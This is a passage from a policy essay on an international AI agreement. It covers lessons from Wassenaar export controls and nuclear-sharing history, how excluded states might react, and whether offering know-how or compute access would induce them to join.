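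The controls gave European governments a legal basis for refusing some spyware exports, and German prosecutors later charged managers of one company with evading them. But the spyware trade continued, partly because some of the main suppliers were in countries outside the arrangement, such as Israel. The exemptions for published information and basic research also let anyone continue to post attack techniques online.

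Eight years would be far too slow for AI, because at g = 3 the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 6,000-fold in that time. The draft's 30-day emergency changes would avoid the delay, but they would leave no time for the kind of objections that exposed the flaws in the intrusion-software rule. A temporary rule with an automatic hearing before renewal might be a reasonable compromise.

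Wassenaar adopts new controls by consensus, and its members had great difficulty agreeing on them after Russia, which still had a vote, invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies therefore began to coordinate controls on technologies such as quantum computers outside the arrangement. An AI agreement run by the United States and China could deadlock in the same way, even though only two countries would need to agree.

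### How it looks from outside

An excluded state may develop its own methods. Britain built its own atomic bomb after Congress cut off nearly all sharing of nuclear know-how in 1946. The United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. The amended American law allowed the sharing of weapon designs only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, so it rewarded the independent development that the secrecy was meant to prevent.

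Woodward and Rogoyski see the same pattern in satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped, it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski expect restrictions on frontier AI to encourage similar duplication, even among American allies. After the order of June 2026, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

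But even if excluded states want an independent research base, Woodward and Rogoyski find no state other than the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability. About 70% of the national AI projects they cite involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. For most non-parties, exclusion would therefore be more likely to create resentment than a rival programme. The danger is greatest if a country with strong developers and its own chips stays out, because it could respond by building its own models.

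### Know-how as a reason to join

The parties could also offer some of the know-how to states that join. The nuclear treaty makes a similar offer in Article IV, which gives members a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager modelled bargains in which the leader in a dangerous technological race shares technology with the states behind it, and they agree in return to develop only safe applications. Such a deal can leave both sides better off than a race, which tempts each of them to deploy a technology before it is safe.

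The main difficulty is that peaceful know-how offered to a state for not racing to build a dangerous technology can also help it race. Suppose the technology would be worth 100 to a state that is behind, that the state has a 20% chance of getting it alone, and that trying costs 10. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10, so an offer of peaceful know-how worth 15 should persuade the state to stop. But if the know-how also raises its chance of success to 40%, racing is worth 30 once it has the know-how. The parties must then threaten a penalty worth more than 15, or the state will take the know-how and race anyway.

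Nuclear history gives some reason to worry about this. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. But Nicholas Miller has argued that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, because they make a country easier to watch and more exposed to sanctions.

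The MIRI team instead proposes offering new members access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses, and technical and financial help for poorer countries. Access to computing power has one important advantage over know-how as an inducement, because the parties can cut it off if the member breaks the rules. It also lets the member benefit from efficient methods without seeing them, as customers of an AI company already do.

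Some know-how might still be worth offering. Methods that make existing models cheaper to run would help a country that wants to operate its own AI for hospitals or government offices, which Woodward and Rogoyski think most states could afford. Halving the running cost would be worth as much to such a country as doubling its chips. It would also let a hidden cluster run twice as many AI researchers, so the parties would have to consider which models the country already had. The safest methods to offer are probably those that only help to test a model or secure it against misuse, but a government hoping to build a frontier industry would not give up much for them.
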